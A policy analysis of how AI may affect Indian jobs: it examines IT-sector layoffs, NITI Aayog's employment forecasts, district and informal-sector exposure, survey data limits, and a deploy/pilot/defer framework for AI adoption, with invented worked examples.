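Recruitment therefore reacts much more strongly than headcount to small changes in the need for staff. This makes it a good early warning for the AIGEG, but it is easy to misread. Officials who saw only the 55% fall in recruitment might blame AI for all of it. If they looked only at the 3% fall in headcount, they might miss how hard it had become to get a first job.

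Recruitment cuts and dismissals also affect different people. Graduates who are not hired receive no severance pay, do not appear in any count of layoffs, and may never learn that the post existed. A dismissed manager of 45 has savings and experience, but perhaps also a mortgage and skills that fit one employer's systems. A transition plan would need different measures for each group.

### Why one company's cuts are hard to explain

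Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest IT company, announced in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2% of its staff, mainly in middle and senior grades. The chief executive, K. Krithivasan, attributed the cuts to mismatched skills and not to productivity gains from AI, though many people took them as the start of AI layoffs in India. Headcount fell by almost 20,000 between June and September, more than the announced cut, so ordinary departures must have contributed too.

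At least four causes could have contributed. Clients were spending cautiously, and the industry's revenue growth had slowed since the pandemic. TCS had added more than 100,000 people in the year to March 2022, and may not have needed them all once the boom ended. Foreign companies were opening their own technology offices in India, known as global capability centres, and hiring engineers directly. AI was also making it quicker to write and test software.

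Krithivasan's explanation does not rule out AI as a cause, because an employee's skills can become mismatched when software takes over the work they were good at. A company may also avoid citing AI so as not to frighten staff and politicians, or weak demand so as not to frighten investors.

The four causes would leave different traces, which better records could pick up:

| Cause | What it would look like | Records needed |
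|---|---|---|
| Weak client demand | Work and recruitment fall together, in teams with and without AI | Revenue and staff by client |
| Pandemic over-hiring | Firms that grew most in 2021–22 recruit least afterwards | Recruits and unassigned staff by year |
| Foreign companies' own offices | IT contractors hire fewer engineers, but their former clients hire more in India | Job moves between employers |
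| AI | Output per person rises and junior hiring falls most in teams that adopted AI early | Dates and extent of AI use by team |

Provident fund records could help track moves between jobs, because members keep the same account number when they change employer. If most of the people who left a contractor soon appeared on the payroll of an American bank's office in Hyderabad, India would have lost few jobs, even if the contractor's headcount had fallen.

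Records of AI use are the hardest to get, and only the companies have them. The best test would compare teams that serve the same client and do similar work but started using AI at different times. A cut in the client's budget would affect all of these teams, so a larger fall in junior hiring in the teams that started earlier would suggest that AI was a cause. But managers may have given AI first to the teams they already planned to shrink. The AIGEG could remove that doubt by asking a few large companies to introduce new tools to teams in a random order, though the companies would have to agree.

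### NITI Aayog's forecast, rebuilt

India's technology workforce could lose 1.5 million jobs by 2031 or gain up to 4 million, according to the best-known official forecast, NITI Aayog's *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025). The roadmap was released on 10 October 2025, according to Outlook Money's *India At AI Crossroads*. NITI Aayog prepared it with Nasscom and the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), and consulted executives at companies such as Infosys, IBM and Tech Mahindra. NITI Aayog's chief executive sits on the AIGEG, so the group's members are likely to know the numbers.

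The forecast starts from a technology workforce of 7.5 to 8 million in 2023, which is larger than Nasscom's headcount because it includes technology staff in other industries, such as a hospital's programmers. By 2031, the workforce would fall to 6 million if India carries on as usual, or grow to 10 million if it acts. The loss of 1.5 million is measured from the low end of the 2023 range.

The 4 million figure is almost certainly the difference between the two outcomes, 10 million and 6 million jobs. The gain from the 2023 baseline to 10 million is only 2 to 2.5 million, and the roadmap's introduction mentions 2 million additional jobs. The figures "1.5 million lost" and "4 million created" are not directly comparable because they have different starting points.

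NITI Aayog separately forecasts that the number of customer service workers, 2 to 2.5 million in 2023, could fall to 1.8 million or rise to 3.1 million. Chatbots and voice systems would cause the loss, while the gain would come partly from software that translates speech or softens accents, so that Indian agents could take calls that now go to workers in the customer's own country.

Two assumptions produce most of the technology forecast. NITI Aayog expects the IT services industry to grow by 3–9% a year, and the price that clients pay per full-time worker to rise by 5–8% a year, as AI raises output and the remaining staff become more skilled. If the price per worker rises faster than revenue, the industry needs fewer workers:

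workers in 2031 = workers in 2023 × [(1 + revenue growth) ÷ (1 + growth in price per worker)]⁸

The exponent is 8 because there are eight years from 2023 to 2031. NITI Aayog does not set out its full calculation, but this formula comes close to its results. The table starts from the middle of the baseline, 7.75 million:

| Revenue growth per year | Growth in price per worker | Workers in 2031 |
|---|---|---|
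| 3% | 8% | 5.3 million |
| 3% | 6% | 6.2 million |
| 9% | 6% | 9.7 million |
| 9% | 5% | 10.5 million |

If the price per worker rises by 6% a year, the formula gives almost exactly the published figures of 6 million and 10 million. On this reading, the two outcomes differ only in the industry's growth rate, which is 3% a year in the bad outcome and 9% in the good one.

The roadmap attributes the difference to action, mainly a national "India AI Talent Mission" for education, training and research. Better skills may help companies win more work, but the roadmap also lists obstacles that no Indian training programme can control, including geopolitical instability and competition from AI firms in the clients' home countries. India could therefore carry out every recommendation and still get 3%. NITI Aayog doesn't estimate how much growth the mission would add.

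The forecast also relies on productivity estimates that are becoming outdated. BCG observed more than 35 client accounts that were piloting AI and found an overall gain of 10–20% in software development, rising to 50–60% for simple applications. AI agents have become far more capable since then. If clients expect to receive the savings as lower prices, revenue may grow slowly even while the amount of software delivered grows fast.

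The roadmap wrongly puts the technology services sector at 13% of India's total workforce, a figure Outlook Money repeated. The sector's 8 million workers are 1.3% of the 616 million total. The error, probably a misplaced decimal point, does not affect the forecast.

### Checking the forecasts against events

By March 2026, three of the eight years had passed. Headcount grew by 2.3% in fiscal 2026 and by about the same the year before, according to Nasscom, whereas the pessimistic forecast implied a fall of nearly 3% a year. Revenue grew by 6.1%, in the middle of NITI Aayog's range, but revenue per worker rose by only 3.7%, below the 5–8% it expected for the price per worker. If the whole technology workforce grew by 2.3% a year from 2023, it would reach about 9.3 million in 2031, much closer to the optimistic forecast than to the pessimistic one.

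This is modest support at best. Nasscom's figures cover a narrower group of workers than NITI Aayog's forecast, which Nasscom also helped to write. Revenue per worker may have risen slowly only because companies had not yet used AI's productivity gains to shrink their teams. If it starts growing by 8% a year while total revenue still grows by 6%, headcount will start to fall by almost 2% a year.

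Vinod Khosla, an American technology investor born in India, expects something far worse than either of NITI Aayog's outcomes. ICRIER quotes his warning that "all IT services will be replaced in the next five years". Taken literally, this would mean losing nearly 1.2 million jobs a year from an industry of 5.95 million. The industry itself expected to add 135,000 jobs in the year to March 2026. By contrast with Khosla, only 10% of the firms in ICRIER's survey expect AI to reduce their workforce significantly over the next two years, while 17% expect a slight decrease, 44% no major change and 28% an increase.

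Khosla's deadline is still years away, and a collapse could be sudden. Large clients often sign contracts for several years, so even if they adopted AI quickly, headcount might not drop until those contracts ended and clients declined to renew. New contracts, and the number of people they pay for, would therefore give an earlier warning than employment. But a forecast that "all" such services will go needs much stronger evidence than a slowdown in junior hiring, and the employment data so far don't provide it.

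A 2025 study by the software company ServiceNow and the education company Pearson, cited by ICRIER in a separate commentary, is more optimistic. It estimates that AI agents could reshape 10.35 million Indian jobs and create 3 million new technology roles by 2030. Only the second figure can be checked, because "reshape" could mean anything from a new tool to a dismissal. Creating 3 million roles over five years would require 600,000 a year. The industry's net growth is less than a quarter of that, although new roles can also replace old ones without raising the total.

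The same two companies had earlier forecast 4.7 million additional technology jobs by 2027, a number that Parliament's committee repeated in March 2026 without citing a source. The newer forecast is lower even though it extends three years further, but the two studies may define technology jobs differently.

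## Allowing for region, informal work and skill

The AIGEG's plans for workers must allow for region, informal work and differences in skill, which a national list of exposed occupations leaves out. Two towns can have the same number of accounts clerks but very different prospects if one has hardly any other office work. A cook may lose half her income because the families she cooks for have lost their own incomes, even though AI can't do her job.

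### Districts with more than their share

Regional economists look for concentrations with a ratio called the location quotient, which compares a district's exposed share of jobs with the national share:

quotient = (exposed jobs in the district ÷ all jobs in the district) ÷ (exposed jobs in India ÷ all jobs in India)

A quotient of 1 means the district matches the national average. The table uses four invented districts and assumes that 4% of jobs nationally are highly exposed.

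| District (invented) | Workers | Exposed jobs | Exposed share | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology city | 5,000,000 | 800,000 | 16% | 4 |
| Back-office town | 200,000 | 24,000 | 12% | 3 |
| Mixed district | 3,000,000 | 120,000 | 4% | 1 |
| Farming district | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 0.25 |

The back-office town is easy to overlook because it has only a fifth as many exposed jobs as the mixed district, but those jobs make up three times as large a share of its employment. If its biggest office closed, the clerks would all be looking for work at once in a town with few other offices. If the AIGEG ranked places only by number of exposed jobs, most of the help would go to big cities, while ranking them only by quotient could send it to places with very few people, so it needs both rankings.

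It could also split each district's share by the likely effect of AI. Mehta, Awasthi and Mehta (2026), in *GenAI and the Future of Work in India*, sort the occupations in the PLFS into manual, augmentable and automation groups. Calculating each group's share of workers in each district would help distinguish a town of data-entry offices from one of law firms.

District boundaries are the main weakness of this method. PLFS interviewers visit people at home, so the survey counts workers where they live. A woman who lives in Delhi and works in Gurugram, across the border in Haryana, adds to Delhi's exposed jobs. But if her employer cut staff, tea stalls near the office in Gurugram would lose customers. Around the largest cities, the AIGEG would do better to combine neighbouring districts into one commuting area.

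### The evidence on technology cities

Ahmed and colleagues calculated the average exposure of non-farm jobs in each state. Maharashtra, Karnataka, Telangana, Goa and Kerala rank high, while Bihar, Jharkhand, Chhattisgarh and Uttar Pradesh rank low. The pattern fits the location of the technology industry, since Mumbai and Pune are in Maharashtra, Bengaluru is in Karnataka and Hyderabad is in Telangana.

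State averages can mislead, however. Uttar Pradesh includes Noida, a large IT and outsourcing centre on the edge of Delhi. The state has so many other workers that Noida's offices hardly affect its average, so a plan that ranked places by state would put the city near the bottom.

New AI jobs may not appear where old office jobs disappear. Gupta and Singh (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Social Transformation*, a policy paper from the EGROW Foundation, put more than 70% of AI job creation in the largest cities. They cite no source for the figure, but a concentration in large cities is plausible. Bengaluru could then lose support jobs but gain engineering jobs, while a town that relies on back-office work could lose jobs and gain none. A national total might show no change, because Bengaluru's gains could offset the town's losses.

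### Drivers, cooks and guards

Office salaries also pay for other people's work. Suppose an office worker earns 60,000 rupees a month and spends a quarter of it on the labour of local people, such as cooks, drivers and shop assistants, who spend 40% of their own earnings on one another's work. If she loses her salary, local earnings fall by 15,000 rupees, then by another 6,000, then by 2,400, and so on, for a total of 25,000. If a local worker earns 15,000 rupees a month, that total equals the income of about 1.7 workers.

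These figures are invented, but the result is close to a well-known American estimate. The economist Enrico Moretti found in 2010 that each additional manufacturing job in a city led to about 1.6 more jobs in local services. The AIGEG should not apply that number directly to Indian layoffs, because it measures the effect of added jobs, and people who lose a job usually draw on savings or find other work. If the office worker soon found a job at two thirds of her old salary, the local loss would also shrink by two thirds, to the income of about 0.6 people.

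Much of this loss would not show up as unemployment. A cook who works in four flats and loses one client has lost a quarter of her income but still has a job. Work for guards, cleaners and company cab drivers depends on the number of people in an office, not their salaries, so it could shrink even if the remaining staff earned more. A fall in graduate hiring would also reduce local spending, because fewer recruits would move to the city, rent hostel beds and buy lunch there.

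### What the redesigned survey can show about a district

Until 2024, the Periodic Labour Force Survey mostly sampled by region, a group of several districts. The 2025 redesign made the district the basic unit and increased the sample to 2.65 times its former size, according to MoSPI, the statistics ministry. *Inside the new Periodic Labour Force Survey*, by two researchers at the Delhi institute NCAER, describes the new estimates as representative at district level.

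That is true of many districts but not all. MoSPI's *Changes in Periodic Labour Force Survey from 2025* (2025) explains that, in one group of states, the districts that together hold about 95% of the urban population are each a separate sampling area. The ministry pools the remaining districts by region, as it does with nearly all districts in the other states.

A representative sample can also be too small to be useful. Each month, interviewers start work in a fixed number of villages or city blocks per district, set by the district's population, and survey 12 households in each. The table applies this to the urban part of a district, assuming 1.66 workers per household, the average in the 2025 data, and a true exposed share of 4%.

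| Urban population | Blocks added per month | Households per year | Workers (approx.) | Margin of error on the 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 million | 1 | 144 | 240 | ±2.5 points |
| 1–2 million | 2 | 288 | 480 | ±1.8 points |
| 2–4.5 million | 3 | 432 | 720 | ±1.4 points |
| Over 10 million | 10 | 1,440 | 2,390 | ±0.8 points |

In a city of 1.5 million people, the survey would find about 19 highly exposed workers in a year. The exposed share could be from 2.2% to 5.8%, giving a quotient between about 0.5 and 1.5. The real margins are wider because the interviews are clustered. The survey can therefore identify a technology city with a quotient of 4, but it can't reliably rank ordinary districts.

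District unemployment rates have the same problem. Business Standard's *Datanomics* (2026) reports that nine of 584 districts had double-digit rates in 2025. The highest was 16.1%, in Papum Pare, Arunachal Pradesh. The allocation rule gives a district that small one block and one village a month, or about 480 workers a year, so its true rate could easily be 13% or 19%. A single rate can also hide large differences between groups within a district, as Business Standard's *District unemployment data needs granular analysis for policymaking* (2026) reports.

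Combining three years of data would reduce the margin for the city of 1.5 million from 1.8 points to about 1. The combined data would suit a map of exposed occupations, which change slowly, but would reveal a sudden wave of layoffs too late. Monthly estimates cover only the whole country, and quarterly ones go down only to state level. To watch for layoffs in particular cities, the AIGEG would also need the provident fund's records.

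### How AI reaches informal workers

Estimates of the number of informal workers differ widely. NITI Aayog's *AI for Inclusive Societal Development* gives 490 million, or about 90% of the labour force, based on a 2024 International Labour Organization report. Gupta and Singh give 71.7%, or nearly 360 million. But 490 million is about 80% of India's workers, which fits the survey evidence better than the NITI Aayog paper's 90%.

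AI can affect these workers directly, through the platforms and tools that they or their customers use. Apps already assign delivery riders their orders and set their pay. Roy and Das Sarma (2025), in *India's fragmented landscape of AI regulation and governance*, describe research that treats such platform work as an extension of informal work. AI has also created jobs labelling images and text to train models, which people can do from a village as well as a city. Some outsourcing companies hire labellers on full-time salaries, but the work is repetitive and many labellers have degrees.

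NITI Aayog found that free audio guides on phones compete directly with professional tour guides at cheaper monuments. Few other informal workers face such a close substitute. ICRIER concludes that the risk of displacement is limited for now in sectors that employ many people at low productivity.

Informal workers can also lose income indirectly, when their customers have less to spend or when displaced workers enter their trade. The calculation is short:

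earnings per worker = customers' total spending ÷ number of workers

In a hypothetical city with 1,000 auto-rickshaw drivers, AI cuts office jobs. Passengers then spend 5% less on rides, and 50 people who have lost other work start driving. Drivers' average earnings fall by 9.5% (0.95 ÷ 1.05 = 0.905). An official who looked only at employment would see an improvement, because none of the original drivers has lost a job and the number of drivers has risen.

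The lowest-paid work looked crowded before AI could have had much effect. Ahmed and colleagues found that elementary occupations, such as labouring and cleaning, added the most jobs from 2018–19 to 2025 but had the slowest real wage growth of the low-skill groups. They suggest that a growing supply of workers may be part of the reason. They also warn that people displaced from medium-skill jobs might add to the crowding by moving into low-skill ones.

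The AIGEG should therefore watch informal earnings more closely than informal employment, but the data on earnings are poor. The PLFS does not separate the return on a self-employed person's equipment from the pay for their labour. It also has no separate questions on revenue and costs, so its data cannot distinguish a driver who earns less because fuel costs more from one who has lost passengers.

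Forecasts of informal incomes need particular caution. Gupta and Singh project that urban domestic workers' household incomes will fall by 15–20%, and they name household robots as the main risk. They list their data sources but do not show the calculation. AI may well reduce domestic workers' incomes before robots do, by eliminating their employers' office jobs.

### NITI Aayog's roadmap for informal workers

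NITI Aayog prepared its roadmap with the consulting firm Deloitte and published it in October 2025, the same month as its forecast for technology jobs. The researchers divided informal workers into 55 types and studied eight more closely: farmers, textile workers, artisans, informal teachers, home health aides, neighbourhood shop workers, tour guides, and tradespeople such as electricians and plumbers.

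They found five recurring problems: unstable income, poor access to markets, little training, weak social protection and low productivity. They trace these to a lack of trust between workers and employers, services that are hard to use, gaps in knowledge, and outdated tools. One of their examples is a health aide in Rajkot who has years of experience but no formal proof of it. Another is a Delhi carpenter who owns a smartphone but struggles with text-heavy government websites, and would lose a day's pay by going to the nearest help centre.

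The main proposal is a national mission called Digital ShramSetu. It would give workers digital records of their skills and past jobs, assistants they can talk to in their own language, and contracts that pay them automatically when they finish a stage of work. An electrician could photograph a fault and learn what to bring before leaving home. The Prime Minister would chair the mission, with separate teams for groups of trades and a unit to work with the states.

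The schedule is slow compared with the pace of AI. NITI Aayog planned a charter for 2025–26, institutions for 2026–27 and pilots from 2027 to 2029, with a national rollout only after that. The agency also assumes hardware costs will fall by about 80% in five years. The voice assistants could work on phones people already own, but the powered suits for farmers and the small repair robots would depend heavily on that fall in cost.

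The roadmap usefully describes workers' problems, but the AIGEG can't use it to estimate how many informal workers AI will displace. When the researchers narrowed down the 55 types, they favoured those in which AI could help with "minimal role displacement", so they were more likely to find workers whom AI could help. They also report surveys and interviews but don't give sample sizes, so readers can't judge how common the problems are.

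The income figures need checking too. NITI Aayog puts informal workers' productivity at $5 an hour and their yearly income at $1,800. Together, these imply only 360 hours of work a year, or about seven a week. The hourly figure is probably adjusted for India's lower prices, while the yearly one is not. Reaching the 2047 target of $14,500 a year would require incomes to grow about 10% a year for 22 years. NITI Aayog does not show how much of that growth the proposed technology would provide.

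Some of the problems have little to do with technology. Agencies commonly keep 30–50% of what families pay for a home health aide. A digital record of the aide's experience might help her find clients without an agency. But automatic payment works only if the family agrees to it, and a family that wants cheap, flexible help has little reason to agree.

### Schooling is a poor guide to skill

A transition plan also has to consider how easily each worker could find something else. Suppose AI displaces 1,000 office workers in one city, with these invented chances of finding similar work:

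| Group (invented) | Displaced | Find similar work within six months | Do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates with good English | 700 | 80% | 140 |
| Workers with secondary schooling and one local language | 300 | 30% | 210 |

The second group makes up 30% of those who lose their jobs but 60% of those who still need help after six months. A plan that allocated support by number of displaced workers would give most of it to people who are less likely to need help for that long.

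The real chances are hard to measure. PLFS interviewers now visit each household in four consecutive months, so the survey can follow a person for only about three months after the first interview. Before 2025 they visited urban households once a quarter, so it could follow people there for about nine months. The redesign improved the monthly figures but made it harder to see what happens to people who lose a job. The survey also has more questions on schooling and training, but none of the additions NCAER lists covers the language people work in or whether they use AI.

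Years of schooling are a weak substitute for such data. Ahmed and colleagues class keyboard operators, who include typists and data-entry clerks, as high-skill because they have many years of schooling. India added 740,000 of these jobs between 2018 and 2025. Yet data entry and clerical work topped ICRIER's list of roles the IT industry was phasing out. Many of these workers have years of higher education but do work that software can increasingly take over.

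Caste also affects which graduates have jobs exposed to AI. *The Privilege of Exposure* compares graduates within the same district and accounts for age and sex. Graduates from the Scheduled Castes, groups historically treated as untouchable, are 0.24–0.27 standard deviations less exposed than upper-caste graduates. For the Scheduled Tribes, mostly indigenous communities, the gap is 0.31–0.37 standard deviations.

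This is hardly an advantage, because a quarter of Scheduled Caste graduates and a third of Scheduled Tribe graduates work on farms or in elementary jobs such as construction labour, compared with 12% of upper-caste graduates. Among salaried graduates, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure on the American indices is associated with roughly 20% higher pay, although the most automatable clerical jobs pay less well. This doesn't prove that exposure raises pay, since people in software and finance differ from others in many ways. But if the AIGEG helped only exposed workers, it would favour graduates who already had the better jobs.

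### Women in office work

In most countries women are more exposed to generative AI than men because more of them do clerical work. The Indian evidence is mixed. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that women's non-farm jobs are on average 35% more exposed than men's on Felten's index and 15% more exposed on Eloundou's. But the 35% is hard to interpret because they compare the absolute values of the average scores. Scores on Felten's index can be negative, and a larger absolute value then means less exposure.

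Among upper-caste graduates, by contrast, *The Privilege of Exposure* finds that women are about 0.21 standard deviations less exposed than men. Many women graduates work in teaching or health care, which have low exposure scores, while men hold more of the software and finance jobs. Both results could be right, because they cover different groups. Less-educated men often do construction work, which lowers the average exposure of men as a whole.

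For the AIGEG, the average matters less than what work a displaced woman could find next. A clerk who needs childcare and a safe journey home can't consider every vacancy in the city, so two people with the same job and exposure score may have very different chances of finding new work.

### Language and small firms

AI works less well in Indian languages than in English because models have far less text to learn from. For now, this protects the jobs of some call-centre agents who work in Indian languages, but it also makes AI less useful to a carpenter who speaks one of them. Better models would help the carpenter but put the agents' jobs at greater risk.

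NITI Aayog expected Indian models to cover all the languages listed in the constitution by 2026. But a model may cover a language and still work poorly in it, and the list omits some widely spoken languages, such as Bhojpuri. The AIGEG could test the tools in each language with real calls and tradespeople's questions, and raise an occupation's exposure score only where the tools worked.

The IIT Madras researchers consider the economics of access to AI a distinctive influence on how much of a job it takes over in India, IANS reports. They want the most advanced AI to become more affordable, not just more available. A subscription at a hypothetical price of 500 rupees a month would cost 8% of a self-employed woman's average earnings, but under 3% of a salaried woman's.

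Small firms also have fewer workers over whom to spread the cost of setting up an AI system. If installing software and training staff costs 100,000 rupees, a firm of 500 pays 200 rupees per worker and a firm of five pays 20,000. Slow adoption may protect the small firm's staff from automation for a while. But if a larger competitor uses AI to cut its prices, the small firm could lose customers and its workers their jobs, even if they never used AI themselves.

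### An agent and an electrician

A hypothetical woman of 26 lives in Delhi and answers calls in English for an American insurer at an office in Gurugram. She earns 30,000 rupees a month. An electrician who does repairs in her neighbourhood earns 20,000, the figure NITI Aayog gives for one trained electrician in Delhi with a family of five. The other numbers here are invented. Her exposure score is 0.80 and his is 0.10, so the average of 0.45 is a poor measure of either worker's exposure.

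The insurer replaces most of its agents, including her, with a voice system. She is out of work for four months and then finds a job at 24,000 rupees a month, so she loses 168,000 rupees over the year, or 47% of her old income. Several of the electrician's customers worked in the same office and now put off repairs, so he loses 24,000 rupees, a tenth of his income. Their average loss is 96,000 rupees, which is four times his loss and 57% of hers.

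The provident fund would record that she had left her job, and the PLFS could count her as unemployed if interviewers visited during those four months. The electrician would count as employed all year. He also has less room to cut his spending, since his income was already lower and supports five people. The photo tool in NITI Aayog's plan might help him more than a training course. If it saved him enough wasted trips to fit in one extra 500-rupee job a week, he would recover the 2,000 rupees a month he had lost, provided that the tool worked with his Hindi and enough of his neighbours could still afford repairs.

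## Sorting AI uses into deploy, pilot and defer

Once the AIGEG knows which workers and towns are exposed, it has to decide what to recommend about the software. The order requires it to sort uses of AI into categories "such as" deploy, pilot and defer, according to how ready India is for each use. The order does not define these categories, but in ordinary English "deploy" means that a use can spread now, "pilot" that it should be tried on a small scale first, and "defer" that it should wait.

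The order also names four tests of readiness without explaining them. A plain reading would be:

- data availability: whether accurate records exist for the system to learn from and work with;
- skills: whether the people who run, check and use the system know how to;
- legal frameworks: whether the law settles who is responsible for mistakes and what data the system may use;
- capacity for labour adjustment: whether workers could find other work about as fast as AI takes over theirs.

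The labour test is unusual. The European Union also sorts AI systems, but by possible harm to people's safety or fundamental rights, according to the European Commission, and it keeps lists of high-risk uses that it can revise. Job losses alone, even ten thousand of them, would not make a system high-risk under the EU's rules.

### What the Survey meant and the order left open

The three categories come from the Economic Survey's principle of "Sequencing over Speed". In the roadmap at the end of the Survey's chapter, firms would experiment first, the government would expand selected uses once the experiments had produced evidence, and binding rules would come last.

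That sequence suits "pilot" and "deploy", because a use could move from one to the other as the evidence came in. It suits "defer" badly, because a deferral matters most in the early years, before a use has spread, when the government would have no binding way to enforce it.

The Survey also lists uses that need non-negotiable limits, including predictive policing, facial recognition and software that infers people's emotions. "Defer" is the wrong label for a use the government never wants, because it implies the use will be acceptable later. The words "such as" would allow the AIGEG to add a category for such uses.

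A bank planning a voice system could not learn the following from the ministry's order:

- how ready is ready enough on each test;
- whether excellent data can make up for poor prospects for the staff;
- whether the whole group decides, or its chair, or the ministry responsible for banks;
- how often somebody reviews a label;
- whether a private company has to obey it.

An office memorandum cannot bind private firms, so for them a label is probably advice unless another authority enforces it. How often labels are reviewed matters more for AI than for most technologies, because a label based on the models available in spring could be out of date by autumn.

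The order does not say how broad a "use case" is. "AI in customer service" covers both software that finds a customer's file for a human agent and software that replaces the agent, and the two could need different labels.

### Three worked cases

The labels and scores in these cases are illustrative. They are not the AIGEG's.

**Crop advice in local languages.** A farmer phones a service, describes the yellow spots on her chilli plants in Telugu, and is told what to spray and when. Data are a weak point, because AI still does worse in Indian languages. The farmer needs few skills beyond using a phone, but agronomists have to check the answers. The law is also unsettled on who bears the loss if bad advice ruins a harvest. According to Deshmukh, the IIT Madras researchers list responsibility for AI's mistakes among the subjects that need more study.

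Few workers would lose out to AI software that advises small farmers, because most of these farmers pay nobody for advice and government farm advisers could use the software to reach more villages. But the software could give a million farmers the same wrong advice in a week, far more than the one village a human adviser would mislead. The sensible label is therefore "pilot", with a move to "deploy" one crop and one language at a time.

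An AI customer-service agent that replaces call-centre staff is more ready than crop advice on the first three tests. A large company has years of recorded calls and engineers who can run the system, and existing contract and data-protection law covers most of what the agent would do.

Whether the software passes the labour test depends on where the agents work. Suppose the company employs 6,000 agents in the back-office town from the earlier example, where other employers have 300 suitable vacancies a month. If the company replaces all 6,000 at once, they will need twenty months to fill enough vacancies for everyone, even if nobody else applies, so the label there should be "defer". In a technology city with 5,000 suitable vacancies a month, the same software could be labelled "pilot" or even "deploy". A single national label would therefore be wrong for at least one of the two places.

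**Automated loan decisions.** Banks have long credit histories for salaried customers but little data on people like the Delhi electrician, so a system could be much less accurate for the second group. Wrongful refusals would also be hard to find, because a bank sees which borrowers fail to repay but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. A good pilot would find out by lending small sums to a few refused applicants chosen at random.

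The law also needs work, since a refused applicant should get a reason and a person to appeal to. The jobs at risk belong to clerks and sales staff spread over many branches, so losing them would be easier to absorb than the closure of one big office. This use should be classed as "pilot", with AI recommending and a loan officer deciding. The bank should record how often officers overrule the system, to check that they are making the decisions themselves and not just accepting every recommendation.

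*AI reads the pink slip. Politicians don't* (Aiyar, 2026) reports that bots are already calling customers and closing loans at Bajaj Finance, a large Indian lender. Selling a loan by phone is a different task from judging who should get one, but lenders could be using AI for either before that use is labelled deploy, pilot or defer.

The table gives each case an invented score from 0 (not ready) to 1 (fully ready). A score of 0.6 or more means "deploy", 0.4 to just under 0.6 means "pilot", and anything lower means "defer".

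| Test | Crop advice | Call-centre agent, back-office town | Loan decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Skills | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Law | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Labour adjustment | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.63: deploy | 0.70: deploy | 0.58: pilot |
| Lowest score | 0.5: pilot | 0.2: defer | 0.4: pilot |

The call-centre agent ranks as the readiest of the three systems if the AIGEG averages the scores, but last if it goes by the lowest score. Giving labour adjustment more weight in the average would not help much, because labour would need over 70% of the total weight, with the other tests sharing the rest equally, before the average fell to "defer".

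The AIGEG should make labour adjustment a separate test that each AI use must pass. In a combined score, the strengths of the most polished systems would nearly always outweigh the harm they do to workers, because what makes a system good at a job also makes it good at replacing the people who do it.

### The case for managing the pace

The dispute in India is about how fast firms should use AI, separate from the worldwide argument over how fast laboratories should build more powerful models. CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) reports that India is not yet at the frontier of model development, so analysts consider wider adoption and its consequences the more immediate concern.

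In the back-office town, the pace of job losses affects how long agents go without pay. If all 6,000 lose their jobs together, they wait ten months on average for another, a total of 60,000 months without pay. If the company replaces 300 agents a month, all 6,000 jobs are still lost, but each agent can move straight into a vacancy.

Suppose a human agent costs 25,000 rupees a month and software that does the same work costs 10,000. Over those 60,000 months, the fast route saves the company 900 million rupees, while workers lose 1.5 billion. The 600 million difference is what the company spends on software to do work that idle people could have done. This calculation assumes that the service is equally good either way and that the speed of AI adoption doesn't affect the number of vacancies.

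Nageswaran, the Chief Economic Adviser, is the most prominent person to hold this view. In 2025 he told business leaders that India needs eight million more jobs every year and cautioned them against deploying too much AI at workers' expense (Outlook Business, *CEA Nageswaran Urges India Inc to Balance AI Ambitions*, 2025). In February 2026 he warned that rapid change without careful, calibrated action could cause social and economic instability (Business Standard, *AI progress will not happen by 'drift', needs urgency*, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence and India's Industrial Strategy*, an essay in the policy journal The India Forum, predicts a large underclass of insecure workers and recommends "moderating the speed and extent of technology adoption".

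Public money is also limited. According to Outlook Business' *Economic Survey Warns that India's Labour Market Faces a Greater Threat*, the Finance Ministry's economists have warned that if companies ignore the effect on jobs, the state may have to tax the profits they make from replacing workers, which would leave everyone worse off. Training places are scarce too. By the end of June 2026, the main national scheme had certified 25,466 people in AI-related roles, fewer than half of the 53,449 who had enrolled, Business Standard reported. Sudden layoffs in even one large city could exceed that number.

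### The case against, and the replies

Vaishnaw, the AIGEG's chairman, has stressed speed of adoption more than caution. At the World Economic Forum, he emphasised "large-scale AI diffusion" (Digital India's *India in first bouquet of AI Nations, focused on diffusion and ROI*). Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the IT company Infosys, dismisses fears of widespread job losses and thinks India could lead the world in adopting AI, with opportunities for small businesses and young workers (Free Press Journal's *AI Will Not Destroy Jobs, India Can Lead Global AI Adoption* (2026)). He has an interest in adoption because Infosys sells technology services, but his argument has force. Cheaper services can bring in customers, and the firms that adopt AI may create the vacancies that displaced workers need.

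The best reply on productivity is that some automation raises it very little. Economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this "so-so" innovation, which removes jobs without creating many new roles. BasisPoint Insight's *The Case For a Robot Tax* argues that policy should discourage it and favour uses that create a wide range of new work. The article adds that AI companies might at first sell below cost to win a market as large as India's.

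That would undermine the protection that low wages give. If the clerks' software in the earlier example cost 10,000 rupees a month at a discount and 20,000 at full price, the break-even wage would rise from 25,000 to 50,000 when the discount ended. For a firm that had used the discount to replace a clerk earning 30,000, the software would then cost more than it saved, but the clerk would already have lost the job.

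Export clients are a harder problem for advocates of pacing. Exports bring in nearly four fifths of the technology industry's revenue, so a "defer" label could influence customers who provide at most about a fifth of it. If the label kept Indian contractors from using AI, foreign clients could end their contracts and buy the software directly. The only good reply is that the AIGEG can limit deferrals to services for customers in India and prepare for job losses in export work.

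Critics also doubt that officials can predict what AI will do. Sushant Kumar, who teaches public policy at the Jindal School of Government and Public Policy, argues in *AI hype risks misguided policy choices for India* that AI will take decades to have a substantial effect across industries, so policy should develop gradually and not follow speculative views. NITI Aayog's two forecast outcomes for India's technology jobs in 2031 differ by four million, which supports his doubts.

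But his argument counts equally against big-budget programmes to spread AI, which he also criticises. It is also a good argument for pilots, because they measure effects instead of forecasting them. If a bank tries a voice system in two cities, officials can count how many human agents found other work within six months. Kumar's timescale looks too long for office work, given how quickly AI agents have improved in 2026, and a slow average across all industries can hide a fast change in one.

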